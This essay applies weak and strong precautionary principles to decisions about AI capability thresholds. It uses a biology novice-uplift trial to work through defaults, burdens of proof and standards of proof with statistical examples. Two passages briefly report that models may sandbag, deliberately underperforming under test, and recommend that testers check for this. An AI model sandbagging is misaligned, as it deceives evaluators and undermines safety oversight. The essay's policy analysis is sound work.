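# Strong and weak precautionary principles in decisions about dangerous AI capability thresholds

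## What a borderline capability result is and what has to be decided

A precautionary principle calls for protective action against a serious threat before scientists have established that the threat is real. Such principles come mainly from environmental and public-health regulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces them partly to cases like asbestos, where regulators disregarded a possible link with lung disease because it was unproven. By the time proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

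A similar problem now arises in artificial intelligence. Developers test new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, and many promise extra precautions for any model that has them. Some test results are borderline, meaning that their range of uncertainty includes the level of ability that triggers the precautions. Such a result cannot establish whether the model has reached that level, but someone still has to decide how to treat the model. Deciding against the developer means treating the model as if it had reached the level, so that the precautions apply. Defenders of different precautionary principles disagree about when that is justified, and some critics would replace the principles with cost-benefit analysis.

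### Capability thresholds and the if-then rule

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model must receive extra precautions. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, stated the rule this way in a 2024 primer: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also commits to delaying deployment, or even development, if the precautions are not ready in time.

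In the primer's detailed example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should neither deploy the model nor keep it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes if-then rules as a key part of the safety frameworks that AI companies now publish, and notes that several developers applied heightened safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models had crossed a capability threshold.

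A capability threshold is a proxy for what people ultimately care about, the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries often limit risk directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, but they judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the main basis for a decision. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because testers can evaluate a model's abilities more easily than its risks.

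The if-then rule depends on whether the model has a capability, but the decision-maker has only a test result, and the rule gives no instruction for when that result is inconclusive. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts. The experts generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainties, and that the limits of current testing make capability thresholds hard to set and to check. Their agreement doesn't settle in whose favour the uncertainty should count.

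### A trial that leaves the question open

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models help beginners with the physical work of making a virus. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 were randomly assigned to also have the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. The other 76 could not use language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers chose a virus that does not cause disease, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group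 had produced them.

The preregistered main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Uplift, the success rate with a model divided by the rate without one, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The raw counts are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with models multiplying it by more than two and a half.

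Nine completions provide very little information, so Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools the evidence from all five tasks. The model estimates an uplift of 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the two upper limits match by coincidence). They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the registered one, though three alternative versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled figures.

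Suppose a developer's policy sets the capability threshold at an uplift of 2, a figure invented for illustration, so the precautions apply once a model doubles the rate at which novices succeed. The result is borderline because the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes 2.

That interval is wide largely because few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 150 participants would have been enough to detect a gap of that size. The tasks proved much harder than expected. At the completion rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so such a trial would usually find no significant difference even if the models had a considerable effect.

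Weak elicitation adds uncertainty that the interval does not measure. Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities, and a test can understate them if the people using the model do so badly. Participants had four hours of training in using language models. Some hardly used them afterwards, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image. Yet heavier users did no better at cell culture, the one task with enough successes to check, so lack of effort is not the whole explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so part of the shortfall was due to the models rather than their users. Models may also sandbag, or perform worse under test than they do elsewhere, which Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed in experiments.

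The result also depends on the choice of task. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every test uses a proxy, and proxies can disagree widely. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do at a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This ratio is not strictly comparable with the laboratory one, because it measures accuracy rather than task completion. Still, a developer who applied the invented threshold of 2 to the computer tasks would not have a borderline case, because the whole interval is above it. The laboratory tasks were proxies too. Participants did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, they did the steps separately, and the DNA assembly was simpler than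 in real work.

Chance or a poor proxy can push a capability estimate up or down, while weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

### From an interval to a probability

An interval shows that the uplift could be above the threshold. Estimating how probable that is requires assuming a distribution for the uplift. The usual choice for a ratio is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the uplift follows a bell curve.

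The natural logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.301 and 0.963. Their midpoint is 0.331, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.39, close to the published 1.42. A 95% interval on a bell curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is 1.264 / 3.92, or about 0.32. The threshold of 2 has a logarithm of 0.693. It therefore lies (0.693 − 0.331) / 0.32, or about 1.1, standard deviations above the midpoint, and roughly 13% of a bell curve lies beyond that point:

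P(uplift > 2) ≈ 13%

The approximation implies an 85% probability that the models help at all (an uplift above 1), close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report from their full statistical model.

The 13% probability depends on which task the threshold refers to and where the threshold is set. Whoever writes the threshold makes both choices before any test begins, and measurement cannot settle them. The 13% is for a typical task. For the core sequence, the pooled estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and the same steps give a probability of only about 7%. For a typical task, the probability would be 41% if the threshold were 1.5 and under 1% if it were 3. At 3, the threshold would also lie outside the interval, and the result would no longer be borderline.

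The 13% figure applies to models from mid-2025. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the later weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' advice on the trial's tasks had become more accurate by 2026. This section uses the figure as an example of a borderline result, not as a guide to what current models can do.

### False clearances and false alarms

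A decision on a borderline result can go wrong in two ways. A false clearance treats a model as below the threshold when it is above it, and a false alarm does the reverse. Given the figures for a typical task, clearing the model has a 13% chance of being a false clearance, and treating it as above the threshold has an 87% chance of being a false alarm. These percentages alone don't show which decision is better, because the two mistakes may differ enormously in how much harm they do.

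Statisticians call these two errors type I errors (false alarms) and type II errors (false clearances). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that ordinary science guards mainly against false alarms, because a false claim accepted as knowledge distorts later work, whereas a missed effect may only slow progress. In regulation a missed effect can be disastrous, so some philosophers interpret precaution as a preference for false alarms when regulators cannot reduce both errors at once.

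The preference matters because a decision-maker who adopts scientific convention will lean the other way. Hong and colleagues used the conventional 5% limit on the chance of reporting a benefit where none exists. A regulator might clear every model that shows no significant benefit in a trial like theirs. Given the internet group's completion rate, a model that tripled the odds of success would have an uplift of about 2.65, well above the invented threshold. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting an effect that large, so the regulator would have a 27% chance of clearing such a model.

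Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI policy as a whole, which they call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### Default, burden of proof and standard of proof

A borderline result shows how the default, the burden of proof and the standard of proof can be separated, though arguments about precaution often conflate them.

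The default is how a model is treated while the question is open. Toxicologists routinely use a default when they divide a dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100, to set an acceptable dose for humans until better information arrives. The division provides a margin of safety and doesn't imply that humans are a hundred times as sensitive. For AI models, the wait for better information can be long. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026.

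The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the question, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. Suppose the standard is a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, so that a model below it is cleared and a model above it is subject to the precautions. The developer points to the core sequence, where the chance is 7%, and the regulator points to the typical task, where it is 13%. If neither can show that its figure is the right one, the side with the burden of proof loses, so the precautions apply if the burden is on the developer and the model is cleared if it is on the regulator.

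If the standard changes, who bears the burden of proof may stop mattering. With a standard of 20%, the model passes on either figure, and with a standard of 5% it fails on either. So a demand that developers prove their models safe could be mild or severe, depending on the standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a misconception that reversing the burden requires absolute certainty; the proponent of an activity has to show safety only to a certain threshold.

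The default is independent of both. A government could restrict access to a model during testing but require its own regulator to prove that the model has crossed the threshold before making the restriction permanent. It could also allow release during testing and place the final burden of proof on the developer.

### The common form of precautionary principles

Most precautionary principles have three elements, which the philosopher Daniel Steel calls a tripod: a threat, a level of evidence and a precaution. If a threat is serious enough and the evidence for it meets a stated knowledge condition, the principle recommends a particular precaution. The economist Alan Randall uses a similar form: if there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, we should apply a remedy more potent than R. Much of the disagreement between rival principles is about how to define these elements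 and how far a change in one should alter the others. For instance, a principle might accept weaker evidence when the threat is more serious or the remedy less burdensome.

An if-then rule for AI models already supplies two of the elements of a precautionary principle. Capability X describes the threat, and mitigations Y are the precaution. The rule lacks a knowledge condition, so when a result is borderline, someone has to decide whether a 13% chance of crossing the threshold is enough to require the mitigations.

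Under the weak principle, best known from the 1992 Rio Declaration, lack of certainty is not a reason to postpone measures against a serious threat. Under the strong principle, exemplified by the 1998 Wingspread statement, precautions should be taken against a threat unless the proponent of the activity shows that the activity is safe enough.

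## The weak principle: uncertainty is no excuse for inaction

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) states the weak principle. It tells states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. This means that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" must not be a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

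### Principle 15 clause by clause

Principle 15 addresses states and concerns the environment, so applying it to AI requires justification. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes that treaties and courts have since extended precaution to public health, food and chemicals, and concludes that it also covers dangerous technologies. The paper acknowledges that some lawyers still confine the principle to the environment. That dispute matters in court, but a regulator or company can adopt the rule as policy whichever side is right.

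The damage must be "serious or irreversible", but the Declaration defines neither word. The philosopher Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, complains that writers on precaution take such terms for granted. Steel seems to use "irreversible" for damage that takes a long time to recover from, and Manson asks how long is too long. The vagueness matters little for biological weapons, because an epidemic started with a model's help would be serious on any definition. It would matter more for a lesser capability, such as helping people commit fraud.

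The phrase "full scientific certainty" rules out the highest standard of proof but doesn't set another. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, note that most precautionary principles have this gap. A rare exception was a Swedish chemicals law of 1985, which required a "reasonable scientific foundation" for precautions. Sandin and colleagues also found no authoritative version that demands action without any evidence of a hazard, so the word "threats" presumably sets some minimum. Courts have begun to define this minimum. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2011 opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied precaution where there were "plausible indications of potential risks".

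A measure is cost-effective if no cheaper one achieves the same goal. Cost-benefit analysis also considers whether the goal is worth the cost. Druzin and colleagues insist on the difference, because Principle 15 mentions only cost-effectiveness. Suppose a developer could keep novices from getting dangerous help either by filtering biology requests or by withdrawing the model. If both work equally well and the filter is cheaper, the filter is the cost-effective choice, but that doesn't settle whether it is worth its cost. Requiring only cost-effective measures also makes Principle 15 less demanding than some rivals. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* contrasts it with a formulation by the risk researcher Terje Aven, which requires caution whenever its conditions hold, without that limit on measures.

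Principle 15 doesn't address the burden of proof. Principle 17 of the Declaration comes closest, since it requires an environmental impact assessment before activities that are likely to do significant harm, but it doesn't specify who loses if the assessment is inconclusive. In 2010 the International Court of Justice considered the question in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river. The court accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the countries' treaty, but held that this did not reverse the burden of proof. A regulator who wants the developer to bear the burden therefore needs a further rule.

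### A rule about arguments or a permission to regulate

Principle 15 uses mandatory language ("shall not"), but lawyers and philosophers disagree about what it requires. Sandin and colleagues interpret it as a rule about which arguments are valid, or "a restriction on dialogue". On this interpretation, it rules out only the argument from ignorance, in which someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it true. An example is "The trial did not show that the model helps novices, so the model does not help them."

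Sandin and colleagues contrast such argumentative principles with prescriptive ones, which tell people what to do, citing the Wingspread statement as an example of a prescriptive principle. They dislike the labels "weak" and "strong" because the two types differ in kind, not degree. Their objection is fair, since making a rule about arguments stricter never turns it into an instruction to act. They also observe that the European Chemical Industry Council moved from a prescriptive version in 1995 to an argumentative one in 1999, which an industry body would have an obvious reason to prefer because it requires less of its members.

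The international lawyer James Crawford interprets the principle as permitting regulation. Druzin and colleagues quote him as saying that the principle can imply that "precautionary regulation is justified" when there is no clear evidence about a risk. They present this as a weaker alternative to their own view that states have an obligation to act.

The weak principle's permission to act under uncertainty is useful mainly to a government whose decision is being challenged. In a World Trade Organization case about asbestos, the appeal judges held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion among scientists. The Court of Justice of the European Union has allowed restrictions where the existence or extent of a risk is unclear because studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, provided that real harm to public health remains likely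 if the risk materialises and that the restrictions are objective and non-discriminatory. A borderline result on an AI capability test is a good example of an imprecise study.

The two interpretations differ on whether a regulator may leave a model unrestricted on the grounds that the evidence is inconclusive. According to Sandin and colleagues' interpretation, that reason is inadmissible and the regulator must find a better one. Under Crawford's, the regulator has done nothing wrong, because the principle permits restrictions without requiring them.

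Suppose the regulator restricts the model and the developer sues. The permission supports the regulator directly. The rule about arguments helps less, because it defeats the complaint that nobody has proved the danger but still lets the developer argue that the restriction is useless or needlessly expensive. Crawford's version should also worry developers because it allows precautionary regulation "until the risk is disproved", and no number of borderline results would disprove it.

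### The triviality objection

In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein places the Rio text at the weak end of a continuum of precautionary principles, among versions "to which no reasonable person could object". He considers it quite sensible that a lack of decisive evidence should not prevent protective measures.

Other critics treat this agreement as a defect. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) reports their objection that no one would claim precautions require certainty. People insure their houses without proof that a fire is coming. If nobody holds the view that the weak principle rules out, accepting the principle changes no decision. Steel describes this as half of a dilemma critics pose, in which weak versions are "true but trivial" and strong ones are incoherent.

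Sandin and colleagues defend precautionary principles against many charges, but they largely concede that the weak principle adds little. Philosophers already regard arguments from ignorance as fallacies, so a principle that bars them "does not seem very demanding". They set such argumentative versions aside as having little philosophical interest.

However, the weak principle is not trivial, because people who endorse it in general don't always follow it in particular cases. A legislator who would never say that precautions require certainty may still vote to wait for proof about a specific chemical. Steel offers historical evidence that such delays have been common. According to Manson's summary, Steel cites numerous cases in which a lack of precaution led to severe harm, and relatively few in which excessive precaution blocked or delayed a useful technology. This record is evidence against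 the triviality objection only if demands for proof caused the delays. Where regulators held back because of expense or lobbying, the weak principle would have made no difference.

### Steel's reply: rules that stall

Steel's main reply is that the weak principle governs the choice of decision rules. He calls it the meta-precautionary principle, under which people facing a serious environmental threat should not treat uncertainty as grounds for doing nothing. A regulator can't use it to decide whether to limit arsenic in drinking water to 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion, but it rules out choosing the limit by a method that produces no answer, or endless delay, whenever the science is incomplete.

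This makes the principle harder to dismiss, because a decision rule can prevent action even when nobody demands certainty. Manson gives Steel's main example, a form of cost-benefit analysis that warrants a precaution only if someone can show that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. If nobody knows how probable the harm is, nobody can show this, so the rule never supports the precaution, however terrible the harm would be. Steel concludes that regulators should not rely on cost-benefit analysis alone.

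An analyst who is willing to use rough probabilities can avoid this criticism. One such probability is the 13% chance that the models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial exceeded the invented uplift threshold of 2, and a calculation based on it would give an answer immediately. The meta-principle therefore rules out demanding a demonstrated net benefit, but not weighing costs against benefits.

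The weak principle leaves many rules to choose from, and Steel's full theory adds proportionality requirements to narrow them down. The philosopher Colin Klein, commenting on a proposal to extend precaution to animal sentience, accepts Steel's view of the principle as a "meta-norm". He expects that laws based on it will probably be less fine-grained than we would hope.

### "No proof of danger" in AI policy

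Some people in AI policy argue that regulation must wait for better evidence, which nobody should be doing if the triviality objection is right. Druzin and colleagues quote the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that any regulation of extinction risks from AI "should be postponed to a time when regulators would enjoy greater knowledge". Taken by itself, this is the kind of argument that Principle 15 excludes.

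McGinnis has other arguments that the weak principle allows. He claims that regulation would impede progress whose benefits are certain and substantial. He could also say that rules written in ignorance would miss their target and so would not be cost-effective. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, made a different argument against a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, saying that the bill concerned "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". If that were true, there would be no threat and the weak principle wouldn't apply, so the dispute would be about how much evidence of a threat is needed, which Principle 15 doesn't specify.

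These are arguments against legislation, and they don't show that developers treat a lack of proof of danger as a reason to release models. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards in 2025 without proof of danger, which suggests the opposite, at least for those companies.

Still, a testing policy can have the same effect without anyone making the argument. Suppose a developer takes the if-then rule to mean that testers must first demonstrate the capability, and applies the precautions only when the whole 95% interval for uplift lies above 2. Suppose also that its trials are as imprecise as the pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues, with a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the logarithmic scale. The lower end of the interval exceeds 2 only if

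ln(estimated uplift) > 0.693 + 1.96 × 0.32 ≈ 1.32

which requires an estimate of about 3.8. If estimates follow a bell curve around the true value, a model with a true uplift of 3 would reach that figure in only about 24% of trials. In the other 76%, the developer would release it without the precautions, although its uplift is well above the threshold.

A trial with four times as many participants would have an interval roughly half as wide. An estimate of about 2.7 would then be enough to trigger the precautions, and the same model would avoid them in about 29% of trials. Under this policy, a developer with a dangerous model improves its chance of clearance by running a smaller trial.

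Sandin and colleagues' version of the principle has difficulty with such a policy, because the developer can apply its rule without offering uncertainty as a reason. Steel's version does exclude it, because the policy withholds precautions precisely when the evidence is poor. His reply to the triviality objection therefore succeeds, provided that the principle applies to decision procedures as well as to spoken arguments.

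### Deciding the borderline result

Under the weak principle, a regulator whose only evidence is the laboratory trial cannot clear the models merely because the trial found no significant effect. That would treat a failure to detect uplift as evidence that the uplift is below the threshold.

The regulator may clear the models for other reasons. With a standard of 20%, a regulator would release them at 13% and still comply with the weak principle, because it would be applying its rule to the available evidence. A regulator might also find that equally capable models are already free to download. Restricting these ones would then achieve nothing, so no restriction would be cost-effective and Principle 15 would not prevent their release.

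If the regulator decides against the developer, it can use the weak principle to answer the complaint that the danger is unproven. It still has to make a positive case for acting, using judgements that don't come from Principle 15. It might argue that an epidemic would be catastrophic, that a 13% chance is too high and that a filter is cheap.

The principle also doesn't protect the developer from repeated demands for evidence, because it stops uncertainty from delaying precautions but not releases. A regulator could restrict a model temporarily, order a larger trial, receive another borderline result and renew the restriction. The requirement that precautions be cost-effective would do little to stop this, because the regulator could meet it each time by choosing the cheapest restriction that works. To prevent repeated renewals, the regulator's own rules would have to state in advance what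 evidence is enough to lift the restriction, who must produce it and by when.

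## The strong principle: the developer must show safety

The strong principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a test result that doesn't show a model is safe enough counts against the developer. The weak principle doesn't assign the burden, so a regulator who relies on it cannot make a developer produce evidence. Critics object that nobody can prove safety, so the strong principle permits endless demands for evidence. Whether they are right depends largely on the standard of proof, which the best-known statement of the strong principle doesn't specify.

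### The Wingspread Statement and a stricter version

In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American advocacy group, held a conference on precaution at the Wingspread centre in Racine, Wisconsin. The resulting Wingspread Statement, signed by 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, says that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and not on the public. The fuller text in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also requires an open, informed and democratic process that includes the people who may be affected and examines every alternative, including no action.

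*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) lists several limits that the Rio Declaration contains and the Wingspread Statement lacks. The Statement doesn't mention costs, makes no allowance for countries with fewer resources, and applies to any threat of harm, whether or not the harm would be serious or irreversible. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that gives slightly unhealthy diet advice as well as one that helps people make a virus.

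The word "should" is also ambiguous. It could mean that governments have a duty to take precautions whatever they cost, or that precautions are desirable but have to compete with a government's other obligations. Kaivanto infers from the context that the signatories meant a duty, but acknowledges that the text alone doesn't establish this. Only the second reading would let a developer argue that a precaution costs too much.

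The environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder gave a stricter version in 2002, which Kaivanto calls "super-strong". If an activity risks significant damage, and scientists are uncertain about the nature or likelihood of that damage, this version says governments should prevent the activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". The Wingspread Statement leaves both the precaution and the standard of proof open, whereas Blackwelder's version requires a ban and, read literally, certainty that the damage will not occur before the ban is lifted. Kaivanto notes that even "beyond a reasonable doubt", the highest standard in American courts, corresponds to a probability above 99% but below 100%.

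Some opponents of precaution put an equally heavy burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. The writer Adam Thierer advocates "permissionless innovation", under which a new technology may go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. A 13% chance that the models in the laboratory trial exceed the invented uplift threshold of 2 is not a compelling case, so Thierer's rule would allow them, whereas Blackwelder's would ban them even if the chance were 1%.

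### Why the developer should carry the burden

One argument for the strong principle is that the developer has information that outsiders lack. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its case about French nuclear testing. Judge Weeramantry argued in dissent that it is logical to reverse the burden of proof when damage may be irreversible, because the party threatening it may hold most of the relevant information. Druzin and colleagues apply his argument to AI developers. A developer has the model's weights, its training data and versions of the model without safeguards, while an outside tester may have only the public product.

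*Shifting the burden of proof*, a blog post about testing language models, argues that a company should not be allowed to release a model merely because an independent team has found nothing wrong with it. Independent testers are likely to have less money, expertise and access to the newest models than the companies do. The post cites drug regulation as a better precedent, since the US Food and Drug Administration makes companies do the research, report the risks and wait for approval.

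The burden of proof also affects how much evidence people collect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri's argument that proponents of an activity have an incentive to investigate it if they must show it is safe. If the law instead treats the activity as safe until someone proves otherwise, proponents may deliberately avoid finding out whether it is dangerous.

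The laboratory trial can be used to check this argument. Under the policy in the previous section, which triggers precautions only when the whole interval for uplift lies above 2, a smaller trial improves a dangerous model's chance of clearance. Suppose instead that the developer must show with 95% confidence that uplift is below 2. If the trial is as imprecise as the one run by Hong and colleagues, the model passes only if

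ln(estimated uplift) < 0.693 − 1.645 × 0.32 ≈ 0.17

which requires an estimate below about 1.18. A model with a true uplift of 3 would pass in fewer than 1% of trials, compared with 76% under the earlier policy. Shrinking the trial could never raise its chance above 5%. A harmless model, with a true uplift of 1, would pass about 70% of the time, and a trial with four times as many participants would raise that to over 99%. The developer of a harmless model therefore has a good reason to pay for the larger trial, as Arcuri's argument predicts.

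These figures assume that the trial measures uplift without bias, but the strong principle gives developers a reason to bias it. A developer must show that its model is safe, so it benefits from poorly trained participants, awkward tasks and a model that performs below its ability. The principle therefore encourages developers to collect plenty of evidence but not to look hard for danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends that testers get versions of the model that they don't have to trick into answering, be able to improve its abilities by further training, and check whether it is deliberately underperforming. To counter this bias, a regulator that adopts the strong principle would need to enforce such rules or choose the testers itself.

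Defenders also appeal to the stakes. *Shifting the burden of proof* compares the destruction or permanent disempowerment of humanity with the benefit of having safe AI a few years or decades earlier, and concludes that caution is warranted. Defenders also argue from fairness, because the developer profits from the model while the public bears much of the risk. Both arguments have force, but they support the strong principle less directly than the arguments from information and incentives, which explain why the developer in particular should have to produce the evidence. The size of the possible loss is a reason to prefer false alarms to false clearances, but a regulator could do that while keeping the burden of proof. Fairness is a reason for the developer to pay for the tests, regardless of which side loses if the results are inconclusive.

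Arcuri also proposes sharing the burden. A regulator would first have to offer some evidence that an activity might do serious or irreversible harm, and the proponent would then have to supply information to get it approved. For biological weapons, the regulator could easily provide such evidence, for instance by citing Zhang and colleagues' finding that language models made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. Requiring this evidence first would still protect developers from having to disprove every imaginable danger.

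### The standards in proposals for AI

Druzin and colleagues set the most demanding standard among proposals for applying the strong principle to AI. They argue that states should not authorise AI products until developers fully understand the products' potential adverse effects, including any threat to human existence. The wording resembles the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not proceed where their potential adverse effects "are not fully understood". Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support to count as an established interpretation of the precautionary principle.

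Requiring developers to fully understand their models is close to Blackwelder's standard of certainty, and would probably keep every large language model off the market, including those already on sale. Some of the documents Druzin and colleagues cite in support are milder. An official commentary on the Council of Europe's AI treaty says that some developers cannot proceed unless they are "reasonably sure" that their innovation will not have harmful implications. The Californian bill vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to implement safeguards. A developer could meet either standard without fully understanding its model.

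*Shifting the burden of proof* asks for evidence of safety, which a government or government-approved body would review. It says that nobody can yet say concretely what evidence would be sufficient, but suggests as one criterion that developers should understand all or nearly all of a model's decision-making. It recommends erring on the side of caution until developers can show safety.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) uses numerical limits on risk, instead of understanding, as the standard. Regulators would define categories of risk and set a limit for each, and a developer would have to show that its practices keep the risk below the limit. The paper suggests 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. The precedent is nuclear power, where a reactor's designer must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in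 10,000 years. The paper doesn't state how confident the regulator must be that the risk is below the limit. A developer whose best estimate is 1 in 200,000, with an uncertainty range that extends to 1 in 20,000, could therefore pass or fail.

Raman and colleagues come closest to specifying that missing element. They also want developers to demonstrate safety, and they say a developer may compare uplift with a threshold using either its average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval. These tests give opposite results for the laboratory trial with the invented threshold of 2, because the pooled estimate is 1.42 but the upper end of the conventional 95% interval is 2.62.

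If the interval includes the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend further work with a larger sample, but they don't limit how often a regulator may ask for it. They do reject thresholds that count every detectable or statistically significant increase in ability as intolerable, since these would penalise developers who measure carefully.

Their example of a threshold also shows how much depends on the unit of measurement. They suggest treating a model as an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points. In the laboratory trial, the approximate 95% interval for the difference between the groups' rates of completing the core sequence runs from a 9-point fall to a 6-point rise, so the result would be well below this threshold. But an absolute threshold is lenient when success is rare. A model that raised the probability of success from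 1% to 20% would make success twenty times as likely and still fall below the threshold.

### Why no trial can show that there is no risk

Even a trial in which nothing goes wrong leaves some risk open. Suppose a dangerous outcome has a probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

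(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If none of the 77 people with language models had completed the core sequence, the upper bound on their success rate would still have been about 4%. A thousand trials without a success would reduce the bound to 0.3%, and no finite number of trials would reduce it to zero.

Requiring more confidence raises the upper bound on the probability of harm. At confidence level C, the bound after n tests without harm is 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n), which approaches 1 as C approaches 100%. If complete certainty is required, a clean record of any length cannot rule out any probability of harm below 1, so developers could never meet Blackwelder's standard by testing.

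Five of the 76 participants without language models completed the core sequence using only the internet. A developer that had to show that nobody with access to its model could succeed would therefore fail even if the model were useless. Comparing people with and without access to the model avoids this problem by measuring how much the model adds.

By the same formula, a developer relying on clean trials alone would need about 300,000 of them to show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 100,000. The trials would also have to be independent, and repeated tests of one model often are not, because a weakness in the test or the model can affect them all. Nobody could run such trials for an event like a biological attack.

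*Affirmative safety* therefore relies on evidence besides the model's outputs, including its internal workings, its training and the developer's security. The paper quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen warning signs on earlier flights, and Feynman observed that avoiding catastrophe until then did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless they completely understood the danger. But in 2024 the paper acknowledged that research on the detailed workings of neural networks had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

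### How the standard decides the borderline result

A more realistic version of the strong principle asks the developer to show, to a stated level of confidence, that uplift is below the threshold. Only the upper side of the uncertainty matters for this purpose. The one-sided upper bound on uplift is

upper bound = exp(0.331 + z × 0.3225)

where 0.331 is the midpoint of the pooled interval on the logarithmic scale and 0.3225 is the standard deviation, given as 0.32 above. The value of z depends on the standard of proof. It is 1.645 for 95% confidence and 0.842 for 80%.

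With a 95% standard, the upper bound is about 2.4, above the threshold of 2, so the developer fails to show safety and the precautions apply. With an 80% standard, the upper bound is about 1.8, so the model is cleared. The result changes at about 87% confidence because the estimated chance of exceeding the threshold is 13%.

Moving the burden to the regulator changes the outcome only under the 95% standard. A regulator who had to show that uplift is above 2 would fail at either confidence level, and the model would be cleared. The lower bounds are only about 0.8 at 95% confidence and 1.1 at 80%. With an 80% standard, the model would also be cleared if the developer bore the burden.

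The Wingspread Statement gives no reason to prefer either standard. The 95% figure is a scientific convention, and a regulator deciding about a weapon-related ability might reasonably require 99%, or accept 80% if the precautions would be very expensive.

### The cost of proof near the threshold

A developer that fails the 95% standard could run a larger trial. If everything else stays the same, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of participants. The original trial had 153, so the number needed to bring the upper bound down to 2 is

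n = 153 × (z × 0.3225 / ln(2/u))²

where u is the measured uplift. As u approaches 2, the logarithm in the denominator approaches zero and the required number grows without limit.

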